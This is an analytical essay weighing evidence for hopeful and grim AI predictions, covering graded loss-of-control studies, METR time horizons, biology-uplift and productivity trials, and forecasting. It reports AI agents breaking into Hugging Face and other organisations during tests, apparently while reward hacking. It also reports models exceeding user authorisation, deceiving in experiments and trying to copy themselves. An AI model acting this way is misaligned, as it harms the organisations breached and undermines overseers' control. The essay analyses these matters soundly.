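The evidence on strategic deception is the broadest. Researchers typically placed a model in an invented situation where deceiving someone would help it reach a goal, and some models did deceive. But the researchers had often told the model to pursue that goal or hinted strongly at it. The results don't show whether models would deceive people without such encouragement, or whether the models that did were reasoning about how to deceive or repeating patterns from their training. Uuk and colleagues mention a comparison with 1970s ape-language research as a warning against reading human-like strategy into behaviour that may have a simpler explanation.

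Autonomous replication was also graded "speculative", but because its two studies disagreed and neither outweighed the other. Pan and colleagues reported that AI systems could copy themselves, while Black and colleagues tested many of the component skills and judged that models still fell short. Both studies scored "reasonable" on construct validity and "caution" on the other two questions, which were better scores than most of the 25 pairs received.

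Two studies offered weak evidence for situational awareness, one was speculative, and three pointed against it. One of those three, by Phuong and colleagues, was the only study of the 19 to score "reasonable" on two questions, and so the only one to earn a "highly" grade. The two weakly favourable studies kept situational awareness as a whole from being graded "highly implausible".

Adding up the final scores for all 25 pairs reveals where the studies were weakest.

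| | Reasonable | Caution | Insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | 7 | 15 | 3 |
| Content validity | 1 | 24 | 0 |
| External validity | 0 | 24 | 1 |

No study scored "reasonable" on external validity. Uuk and colleagues suggest that this may be unavoidable for the most dangerous properties, since nobody could responsibly run a fully realistic test. But under their rules, a study needs only two "reasonable" scores to earn a "highly" grade. Six of the seven pairs that scored well on construct validity missed that grade because they covered too little of the property. Broader laboratory tests could therefore produce much stronger grades, for or against, without anyone releasing a dangerous system.

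### How far to trust these grades

All three raters gave the same score in 45 of 75 cases, and two of the three agreed in 29 more. This is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of all their ratings were "caution". Any two raters agreed 72.9% of the time on average, but raters who handed out the same mix of scores at random would have agreed 64.2% of the time. Fleiss' kappa, a standard measure of agreement, expresses the improvement over chance as a share of the largest possible improvement:

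(72.9 − 64.2) ÷ (100 − 64.2) = 0.24

Statisticians usually call that "fair". Another measure, designed for lopsided ratings like these, gives 0.67, or "substantial" agreement. Whichever measure is better, a scale on which most studies get the middle score does little to separate good ones from mediocre ones.

The results also depend on how strict the raters are. Uuk and colleagues estimated that stricter raters would have called six of the eight properties speculative and only strategic deception weakly plausible. More generous raters would have called agency and strategic deception highly plausible, and the other six weakly plausible. Uuk and colleagues didn't test other rules for combining the scores, and they couldn't check the rules against the truth, because nobody knows how plausible loss of control is.

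The studies in the collection were chosen partly for their influence, and striking results attract more attention than uneventful ones. The collection therefore probably contains too many positive findings, which makes the modest grades more believable. But it covers only systems released up to mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

All three raters are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about the dangers of advanced AI. Most of their grades for loss of control are weak, though one would expect the affiliation to raise them. The affiliation may matter more for their conclusion that weak evidence justifies more spending on tests. The raters were also not fully independent of one another, because they had access to the same lists of possible flaws, written by AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

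### The shared premise: METR's time horizons

Both the hopeful and the grim prediction need AI that can complete long projects without help. The best-known evidence that this is coming is METR's time horizon, the length of task that an AI can manage. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Skilled people attempt them against the clock, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, report that for 29% of the 228 tasks METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure instead. Each AI then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

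log(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

Here t is the time in minutes a person needs for a task, p is the AI's chance of success, α reflects how capable the AI is, and β reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. When p is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% time horizon is 2^(α ÷ β). A made-up AI with α = 4 and β = 0.5 would have a horizon of 2⁸ = 256 minutes, or about four hours. It would have an 80% chance of success only on tasks of about 37 minutes, so an AI with a "four-hour horizon" is far from reliable at four-hour tasks.

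In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They calculated that if the trend continued and applied to real work, AI would be able to do many month-long software tasks within five years. METR (2026) repeated the analysis in January with more tasks and got the same doubling time, 196 days. By METR's estimates, the horizon rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023 to about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

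The last of those figures is very uncertain. Timothy B. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR needs some tasks that a model can do and some that it can't. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks METR had, so its true horizon could be anywhere from 5 to 66 hours. At one doubling every seven months, going from 5 to 66 hours would take more than two years. Small choices in the analysis also matter more for the longest horizons. In March, METR (2026) reported that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. METR now warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds in its full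 title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

Nguyen and Fithian examined the construct validity of time horizons, meaning whether they measure ability. Across all of METR's tasks, the time a person needs predicts well how hard a task is for AI, but between 2 and 30 minutes it predicts very little. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. They don't dispute the exponential growth, but they point out that tasks longer than today's maximum of about 30 hours could be unusually easy or hard for AI, so we can't assume that the trend continues to tasks lasting weeks.

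METR itself lists most of the problems with content and external validity. Its tasks are self-contained and a computer can mark them, whereas most jobs involve other people and have no automatic test of success. AI did worse on messier tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result. METR also expects horizons to differ enormously between kinds of work.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a separate measure, has also risen with newer models, which supports the general trend. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the top overall score, 166, but trails an Anthropic model at software engineering. Which model is more capable therefore depends on the kind of work.

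When Uuk and colleagues graded Kwa and colleagues' paper as evidence of agency, they rated it "caution" on all three questions. Those ratings also seem right for the claim that AI can do increasingly long tasks without help, which makes that claim weakly plausible. An exact time horizon above 16 hours deserves much less weight, since METR itself doesn't trust its measurements in that range.

### The grim example: what the 2026 incidents add

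In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, which weakened the usual objection that researchers invented the situations in the loss-of-control experiments. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* reports that Anthropic disclosed similar breaches that month, in tests that staff had set up wrongly. The organisations were real, and nobody had written a story to tempt the models. Engadget's *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is 'the most intelligent and aligned model'* notes that OpenAI slowed its development of advanced models after the Hugging Face attack.

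These incidents should therefore score higher on external validity than any of the 19 studies, although they took place during tests rather than ordinary use. We also can't tell from a few incidents how often AI behaves this way, because people report the runs that go wrong and rarely count the rest.

Construct validity is a bigger problem. Carlsmith's prediction needs AI that seeks power in ways its makers didn't intend. METR investigated the Hugging Face attack in August and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to work out how the test was scored. That looks more like reward hacking than power-seeking. An agent that will break into a company to improve its score is still dangerous. Carlsmith would expect a capable agent to find power useful for that too, but the incident doesn't show this without a further argument. The incidents also don't support his later premise that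 people permanently lose power, since OpenAI was able to stop its agents.

The Hugging Face attack also led to some evidence for the hopeful side. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond what its users authorised. Without the safeguards that OpenAI adds for customers, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This result bears directly on the hopeful premise that AI does what people want, but OpenAI designed the test, ran it on its own models and announced the result while launching GPT-6 Astra. The test also covers only one kind of situation, so a perfect score doesn't guarantee good behaviour in others. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that safety concerns later forced OpenAI to abandon its planned release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra.

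### The hopeful example: a drug, an enzyme, proofs and code

The most relevant medical evidence is a 2025 trial of rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, an often fatal scarring of the lungs. The drug's developer, Insilico Medicine, used AI both to choose the protein the drug blocks and to design the molecule. The company's own paper, *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*, reports that Insilico took roughly 18 months to get from choosing the protein to having a drug candidate. The company then tested the drug's safety in 78 healthy people.

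The next trial was phase 2a, an early test in patients. According to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*, researchers in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks, mainly to find out whether the drug was safe. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis* reports that patients on 60 mg could breathe out 98.4 ml more air at the end than at the start, while those on the placebo could breathe out 20.3 ml less.

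Random assignment and a placebo make this trial a fair test of whether the drug works, so its construct validity is reasonable. But each group had only about 18 patients, so a few unusual patients could shift the average a lot. Twelve weeks is also too short to learn whether the drug helps people live longer. Researchers still have to confirm that the drug works, and they plan a similar trial with 60 patients in the United States.

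The trial also provides little evidence about whether AI made the difference, because nobody had human chemists work on the same problem without it. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* concludes that the programme supports using AI to choose targets and improve molecules when the target is well characterised, which is a far narrower claim than one about medicine in general. Any time saved was in the laboratory, which isn't the slowest stage of drug development.

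Anthropic's enzyme claim is closer to the kind of discovery Amodei has in mind, but the evidence is worse. In September 2026 the company announced that its model Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reports that a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. The enzyme system may still be real and important, but until somebody establishes what Claude contributed, we can't use the announcement to judge AI's ability to make discoveries.

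Mathematics is much easier to check. In October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by a model it had not released, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*. Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that the other results could contain errors. A proof that passes is correct whoever wrote it, but people still have to confirm that it proves the intended statement and decide whether the result matters.

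The manuscripts are better evidence for the premise both sides share than for the hopeful one, because proving unsolved theorems is one of Amodei's tests for powerful AI. But biology research needs patients and cell cultures, and mathematical proofs don't, so success in mathematics can't establish how much AI would speed up biology.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines the ordinary work of 802 software developers at a company whose technology chief set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output with AI within a year. The company counted pull requests, which are sets of code changes submitted for colleagues to review. The monthly average per active developer more than doubled between early 2025 and April 2026, from 21.2 to 44.3.

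Some of this increase might have happened without AI, so he and his colleagues compared the change in each developer's output after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their preferred estimate was that AI had raised output to 46% above its earlier level by April 2026. The gain was about 12% when a developer started using AI and grew with use. Other statistical methods gave average gains after adoption of between 14% and 42%.

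He and colleagues also checked whether developers were gaming the target. The typical pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61, so people weren't splitting their work into smaller pieces, and longer hours explained at most a fifth of the gain. But none of these checks measures how useful the extra code was. The company was an unusually favourable place to try AI, with no limits on spending and many new projects, so He and colleagues consider their estimates closer to an upper bound than an average. The earlier studies they cite found effects ranging from a 19% slowdown to tasks done 56% faster.

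Output 1.46 times as high is well short of the tenfold increase in discoveries that Amodei expects, though he was writing about much more capable AI. The grim prediction is more likely if people stop noticing AI's mistakes, and people at the company studied were checking less of what AI wrote. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to about 84%. The company didn't have to undo a larger share of changes, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. The company took ten months to reach its target and gained little in its older code. That fits Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast of slow adoption, though ten months is much less than the decades they expect.

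### The grades side by side

The grades in this table are our own, assigned using Uuk and colleagues' method. Each row gives the grade for the evidence on a fairly narrow claim.

| Evidence | Claim | Construct | Content | External | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizons | Shared: AI can do longer and longer tasks without help | Caution | Caution | Caution | Weakly plausible |
| OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts | Shared: AI can do original research | Reasonable | Caution | Caution | Weakly plausible |
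| 2026 incidents | Grim: AI pursues unintended aims on real systems | Caution | Caution | Reasonable | Weakly plausible |
| OpenAI's test of GPT-6 Astra | Hopeful: AI stays within its instructions | Caution | Caution | Insufficient | Speculative |
| Rentosertib trial | Hopeful: drugs designed with AI help patients | Reasonable | Caution | Caution | Weakly plausible |
| Anthropic's enzyme claim | Hopeful: AI makes major biological discoveries | Insufficient | Caution | Caution | Speculative |
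| He and colleagues' study | Hopeful: AI makes skilled workers more productive | Caution | Caution | Caution | Weakly plausible |

Some of these scores are debatable. A stricter reader might give the incidents only "caution" on external validity because they happened during tests, but their overall grade would stay the same. The rubric also fits some evidence poorly. AI agents certainly broke into Hugging Face, and the "weakly plausible" grade applies only to what we can infer from the break-in about other AI systems.

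The scores matter less than the claims they apply to. If we grade the rentosertib trial as evidence that AI will fit a century of medical progress into a decade, its content validity becomes insufficient, because one drug for one disease covers almost none of that claim. The incidents' content validity also becomes insufficient if we grade them as evidence that humanity will permanently lose power. Both full predictions are speculative on this evidence, although parts of each rate higher.

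### Who produced the evidence and who checked it

METR's time horizons have had the most thorough outside check. METR, a non-profit, publishes its results and analysis code, which allowed Nguyen and Fithian, two statisticians at Berkeley, to rebuild its chart and propose better estimates. A computer can check OpenAI's Lean proofs, so nobody needs to trust the company about those.

The study by He and colleagues is harder to check. They have published their code but can't share the data, which belong to the company that supplied them, so other researchers can't repeat the calculations. The company took no part in the analysis, and none of the authors worked there.

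The company that developed rentosertib also produced the main evidence for the drug, a trial with 71 patients. Several reviews now describe this trial, which can make the result look better established than it is, but they all refer to the same patients. A second trial with different patients would test whether the result can be repeated.

AI companies produced much of the remaining evidence on both sides. Anthropic published the enzyme claim and one of the studies that Uuk and colleagues used most, on how models behave when a company plans to replace them. Developers know their models well and can test them before anyone else, but they also decide what to publish and how to present it. For example, OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of how well AI learns unfamiliar puzzles. Live Science reports that the model used special software to get that score, and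 scored 62.7% on the test's standard setup.

A company's admission that its AI broke into someone's computers is more believable than its announcement that its new model never misbehaves, because the admission invites lawsuits and regulation. Some critics say that alarming stories also advertise how powerful a product is. That may explain why a company talks about vague future dangers, but it less convincingly explains why a company would report a break-in that the victim had already made public.

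## Looking for the evidence a prediction leaves out

Everything that supporters cite for a prediction may be accurate, and the prediction may still look much stronger than it is, because they chose what to cite. Grading that evidence can't correct for what is missing. A reader has to go and look for it, one premise at a time:

1. Write down what you would expect to see if the premise were false.
2. Search for that.
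3. Ask how much likelier your finding is if the premise is true than if it is false.

Writing the expectation down before searching helps because almost any finding is easy to explain away afterwards. It also changes what people search for. People who type "AI bioweapon danger" will mostly find warnings, but if they have first written the right-hand column of this table, they will look for experiments and counts.

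| Prediction | Premise or hidden assumption | What to expect if it is false |
|---|---|---|
| Grim, about misuse | AI helps untrained people do dangerous laboratory work | Beginners with AI do no better in a laboratory than beginners without it |
| Hopeful | Speeding up one task greatly increases final output | People do far more of that task but finish few extra products |
| Moderate | New abilities arrive slowly enough for people to adjust | AI goes from failing hard tests to passing them within months |

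### How much a finding should count

Bayes' rule gives the arithmetic for changing one's mind. It is simplest with odds, where a 10% chance is 1 to 9:

odds after = odds before × (chance of the finding if the premise is true ÷ chance of the finding if it is false)

Suppose a reader gives a premise a 10% chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 9, and then learns something that is three times as likely if the premise is true as if it is false. The odds rise to 3 to 9, a 25% chance. If the finding is equally likely either way, the chance stays at 10%, however striking the finding is. If it is three times as likely when the premise is false, the odds fall to 1 to 27, or about 4%.

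Our commuter can check this by counting. After a storm, she thinks there is a 10% chance that engineers have closed the line. She finds the platform empty, which happens on 60% of mornings when the line is closed and 20% when it is open. In 1,000 mornings after a storm, the line is closed on 100, and the platform is empty on 60 of those. The line is open on the other 900, and the platform is empty on 180 of those. So the line is closed on 60 of the 240 mornings with an empty platform, or 25%.

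The same arithmetic shows how much an omission can mislead. A premise might start at 10% and have six separate findings about it. Three are each three times more likely if the premise is true, and the other three are each three times more likely if it is false. Together they cancel out, so the chance stays at 10%. A reader who sees only the favourable three gets odds of 27 to 9, or 75%, without reading anything false. This calculation requires the findings to be separate, so three articles about the same drug trial count as one finding.

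Nobody knows these ratios exactly. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that ignorance matters more than randomness in AI risk, so probabilities aren't always the best tool. It gives the example of a die on which one side certainly has a star and three others might. The chance of rolling a star could be anywhere from 1 in 6 to 4 in 6, and a single probability doesn't show this range. A reader can allow for this by trying a range of ratios. If a finding is between one and three times as likely when a premise is true as when it is false, a 10% chance that the premise is true becomes between 10% and 25%.

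### Misuse: beginners in a real laboratory

Many grim predictions are about people misusing AI, for example to make biological weapons. Carlsmith's argument is about AI that seeks power, so evidence on misuse hardly affects it. People who warn about biological weapons can point out that AI models outscore experts on written tests of laboratory knowledge. They may leave out a trial of whether that knowledge helps a beginner do laboratory work.

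*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks that resembled making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a virus not known to cause disease. The researchers randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet. The other 77 could also use the leading large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the safety filters that normally block dangerous requests. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

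Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Experts and superforecasters had expected 27% and 12%. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial had only nine successes in total, so its result is very imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI runs from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. Even if AI had doubled the odds of success, a trial like this would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting the effect.

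By a rough calculation that gives each hypothesis the underlying success rate that best fits the data, the trial's result is a little over three times likelier if AI made no difference than if it helped as much as the forecasters expected. Someone who thought those two possibilities equally likely before the trial should now, by Bayes' rule, give the larger effect a probability of about 23%. But the result is only 1.4 times likelier if AI made no difference than if it raised the success rate by about 40%, so it barely distinguishes no help from modest help.

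Other results in the paper do suggest that AI gave modest help. More people with AI than without it reached 21 of the 22 steps. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. Someone who reports only that the trial found "no significant difference" is also leaving out evidence.

The trial also tested models from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to have appeared. Its participants had a stocked laboratory, which a real attacker would have to set up, but they were beginners at both biology and using AI. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. The trial is decent evidence that scores on written tests overstated how much AI helped beginners in 2025, but much weaker evidence about how much AI can help them now.

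### Output: more code, few extra releases

Hopeful predictions often start from how much faster people work with AI. The increase in code changes that He and colleagues measured at one company is typical of this evidence. The next thing to check is whether it led to more finished software.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same week one year earlier. A developer from the adopter's own year who hadn't visibly adopted AI might have been using it privately, which would have made the tools look less effective. As a check, they ran the same analysis on coding tools that don't use AI.

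They distinguished three kinds of tool. Autocomplete suggests code as a person types, some agents write code alongside the person, and others work on a whole task alone. The table shows the combined effect of adopting all three.

| Measure | Multiple of the level expected without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
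| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

The gain shrinks at every stage. Demirer and colleagues explain this by saying that people still have to review the code, combine it and decide what to release. They estimate an "elasticity of substitution" of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two matter equally, which is an assumption made here to keep the sums simple, a standard formula for output is:

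output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent of −3 is (0.25 − 1) ÷ 0.25, where 0.25 is the elasticity. If both inputs start at 1, output is 1. Raising AI's contribution to 2.8 raises output to 1.24, and even an infinite AI contribution would raise it only to 1.26. Output can exceed 1.26 only if people do more or AI takes over some of the human stages.

Demirer and colleagues then checked whether people used the extra software. The number of new applications has grown since mid-2025 on the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store and the Chrome Web Store, but has changed little on SourceForge. Total use of new applications in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four sites, and a larger share of them failed to find even a modest audience. The new applications may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet.

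The study doesn't cover software that companies write for their own use, which is a large omission, and its only measures of quality are ratings and downloads. Estimates of the effect on coding also vary widely. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States but has raised code contributions by only 3.6%.

This evidence doesn't refute Amodei, who was writing about far more capable AI and expects bottlenecks himself. It does weaken the inference from "programmers write three times as much" to "we will soon have three times as much of everything". But a critic of the hopeful view might leave out that the effect on finished software is growing as the tools improve. Autocomplete alone raised releases by 10%, and adding both kinds of agent brought the gain to 30%.

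### Speed: hard tests that lasted months

People who expect slow change can cite the weak effect on releases, but they have a harder time explaining how quickly AI has mastered tests that experts designed to be difficult.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best model solved about 5% of them when the set appeared in July 2025. Fourteen months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, and Epoch declared the test saturated, meaning that its scores no longer distinguish the best models. On ARC-AGI-3, the test of unfamiliar puzzles, the best score was 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7% on the standard setup by September.

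The two FrontierMath scores come from different sets of problems, 50 in 2025 and 43 in 2026. Between the two tests, Epoch corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). Those errors may have caused some of the early failures, but they couldn't explain a rise from 5% to nearly 98%. On ARC-AGI-3, the fair figure to compare with March's is 62.7%, not the 99.9% that OpenAI advertised.

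This probably shouldn't do much to change a reader's view of Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that AI will spread slowly through the economy, since they expect the delay to come after invention. The commentator Richard Hanania usefully distinguishes AI's progress from its economic effects. He thinks that people who predicted rapid improvement in AI have clearly been correct, but he also asks where the growth and the job losses are.

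The speed of AI progress matters more for the claim that people will stay in control. If regulators need two years to agree on how to test an ability, and AI acquires it in six months, their rules will be designed for older models. People might still stay in control, but a defender of the moderate view ought to explain how institutions would keep up.

### Why evidence goes missing

When a prediction leaves out evidence, the usual reason is that dull results get little attention. A model that breaks into a company or proves a theorem makes the news, but a trial in which 5% of one group and 7% of another finished their laboratory work does not, even though the trial may bear more directly on the prediction.

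Sometimes the data themselves are incomplete. METR (2026) found that AI slowed experienced programmers by 20% in early 2025, and began a larger experiment that August. It later judged the new results unreliable, mainly because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do some of their work without AI. Those developers were probably the ones AI helped most, so the experiment likely understates AI's benefits. Readers couldn't have known this from the published figures if METR hadn't mentioned it.

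Writers may also leave out evidence because of their audience or interests. Readers who already agree with a writer rarely ask for contrary evidence. Companies want customers and campaigners want donations, and a simple story helps attract both. An omission doesn't have to be deliberate. Amodei's essay from 2024 and Carlsmith's from 2021 could not have cited trials from 2026, but people who repeat their predictions today can.

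A motive to omit evidence doesn't show that a claim is false. The Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, helped to fund the trial by Hong and colleagues, and those companies have an interest in a finding that their products are of little use to terrorists. But the researchers announced their main measure in advance, assigned people at random and didn't tell the assessors who was in which group. Somebody who distrusts the result should look for a flaw in that design. The trial recorded only a small number of successes, which is a far better objection than its funding.

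A source's motive does affect how much we can learn from its silence. Suppose a model may have a dangerous flaw, and independent testers would find and publish it 80% of the time. Their silence is then five times as likely if there is no flaw (100%) as if there is one (20%). If the model's maker would publish the flaw only 10% of the time, its silence is just 1.1 times as likely if there is no flaw (100%) as if there is one (90%). So when a source has a stake in the matter, the right response is to search harder for evidence elsewhere.

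### Asking opponents what would change their minds

It is hard to list the evidence against something you believe. One solution is to ask people who disagree. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this on a small scale in April and May 2023, and *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports the results.

The project brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The worried participants were AI safety researchers and other specialists recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by people in its circles. For eight weeks, participants from both groups read background material, argued online and held video calls in which each person had to summarise the other's view. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31.

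The participants were estimating the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a permanent collapse to fewer than a million people or a tiny economy. This definition excludes a future in which AI rules over a large and prosperous human population, which Carlsmith would count. The median sceptic's estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median worried participant's fell from 25% to 20%, but three of the six who lowered their estimates attributed the change to new attention to AI from governments and the public, not to the sceptics' arguments.

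Each side could state the other's best arguments quite accurately, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the disagreement. They differed more over what counts as evidence. The worried group gave weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics wanted observed examples of dangerous behaviour. Timing also mattered, since the groups gave fairly similar answers, 40% and 30%, when asked about the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters.

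Participants also looked for "cruxes", observations by 2030 that would change their minds. They and the organisers proposed about 250 and made forecasts on the most promising. The table gives the median answers for six of these. Because the medians in a row may come from different people, they don't always fit together exactly.

| Observation by 2030 | Worried: how likely | Worried: risk if it happens / if not | Sceptics: how likely | Sceptics: risk if it happens / if not |
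|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluators conclude that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 25% / 23% | 1% | 1% / 0.1% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% | 6% / 32% | 3% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% | 28% / 17% | 5% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers fight a declared war for a year | 11.5% | 40% / 19% | 2% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
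| Developers try to disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 30% / 18% | 5% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
| US economic growth averages 4% or more | 25% | 25% / 25% | 10% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

Each side would be persuaded most by people like themselves. Economic growth gets a lot of attention in public debate, but it wouldn't change the view of the median person on either side.

The question most likely to bring the groups together was whether evaluators would find AI able to copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, close only about one percentage point of a typical 23-point gap. A positive finding would raise the median sceptic's estimate of catastrophe tenfold, so by Bayes' rule the sceptic thinks that finding is about ten times more likely in a future that ends in catastrophe. But sceptics gave it only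 a 1% chance, and most of the expected agreement comes from the worried group lowering its estimate if evaluators don't find these abilities.

Logic partly explains this, because a person's estimate today should equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Someone who puts the probability at 0.1% therefore can't expect more than a 10% chance of ever raising it to 1%. The exact figures deserve little weight, since there were only 22 participants, chosen because they disagreed, and many forecasts took ten minutes each. The list of observations is more useful, because anyone can check it against events.

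### Where those observations stand in late 2026

The question about self-copying AI is still open. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) judged that models couldn't reliably complete key steps, such as passing the identity checks needed to rent computers. By May, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) was warning that even people with few resources might soon be able to deploy AI agents that copy themselves. In August, *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) noted that agents had tried to copy themselves to another machine in a handful of tests, but that nobody had confirmed an attempt to avoid shutdown outside controlled research. None of this meets the question's criteria, which require evaluators to find all three abilities under realistic conditions. But the evidence has moved in the direction the sceptics thought very unlikely.

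The answer to the question about developers disabling a power-seeking system may already be yes. The question's definition of power-seeking includes hacking that an AI carries out on its own initiative, which fairly describes the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI did stop the agents responsible. Whether stopping some agents amounts to disabling the system is debatable. METR also concluded that the agents were mostly trying to understand how the test was scored, which makes the attack milder than what many participants probably had in mind. Rosenberg and colleagues foresaw that participants might picture different events. A sceptic may have imagined one that met the definition only technically, while a worried participant may have imagined an AI fighting off a government, so the same event can leave both feeling vindicated.

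The sceptics also gave a 20% chance that AI would solve one of several famous open problems in mathematics by 2030, and the worried group gave 10%. In September OpenAI claimed a result on one of these problems, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations that describe how fluids move. If mathematicians accept it as a full solution, an event both groups thought unlikely will have happened four years early. By their own account, this should hardly change either group's view of the danger. The median sceptic's estimate would rise from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant would become slightly less worried.

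## How much a stated date or probability is worth

The participants in that project estimated the risk to a hundredth of a percentage point, and other forecasters name the year in which they expect AI to match people. Anybody can state figures like these, though they seem more informative than a vague sentence. A reader can judge them partly by how accurate similar figures have been.

### What became of 95 dated predictions

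In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) analysed 257 predictions about AI from 1950 to 2012. Of these, 95 gave a time by which AI would match human mental abilities. Armstrong reduced each to a single year to compare them, using the midpoint if the forecaster gave a range and the median answer if the source was a survey of experts.

The predicted years varied widely, with a standard deviation of about 26 years even without the seven predictions that fell after 2100. But just over a third of the forecasters expected AI 16 to 25 years after they were writing, whichever decade that was. The 15 predictions whose year had already passed showed the same pattern, which suggests that newer forecasters were repeating an old mistake. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They rejected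 the theory because only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

A forecaster who always says "20 years" may be reasoning sensibly. Suppose AI depends on one breakthrough, with a 3.4% chance of happening in any given year. The chance that it happens within the next 20 years is then about 50%, and that stays true every year until somebody makes the breakthrough. But the same assumption gives a 10% chance that it comes within 3 years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 67. The forecaster should state that whole range, because "20 years" alone leaves out nearly all of the uncertainty.

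Armstrong and Sotala's conclusion that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's rested on a faulty comparison, and the 2014 paper by Armstrong and colleagues repeated the conclusion. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority instead of a model or an argument, so Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, confirmed the error and pointed out that Grace could find it only because the data were public.

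Armstrong then sorted the forecasters by occupation. In the table, AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, and the percentages are shares of each group's predictions.

| Forecasters | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |

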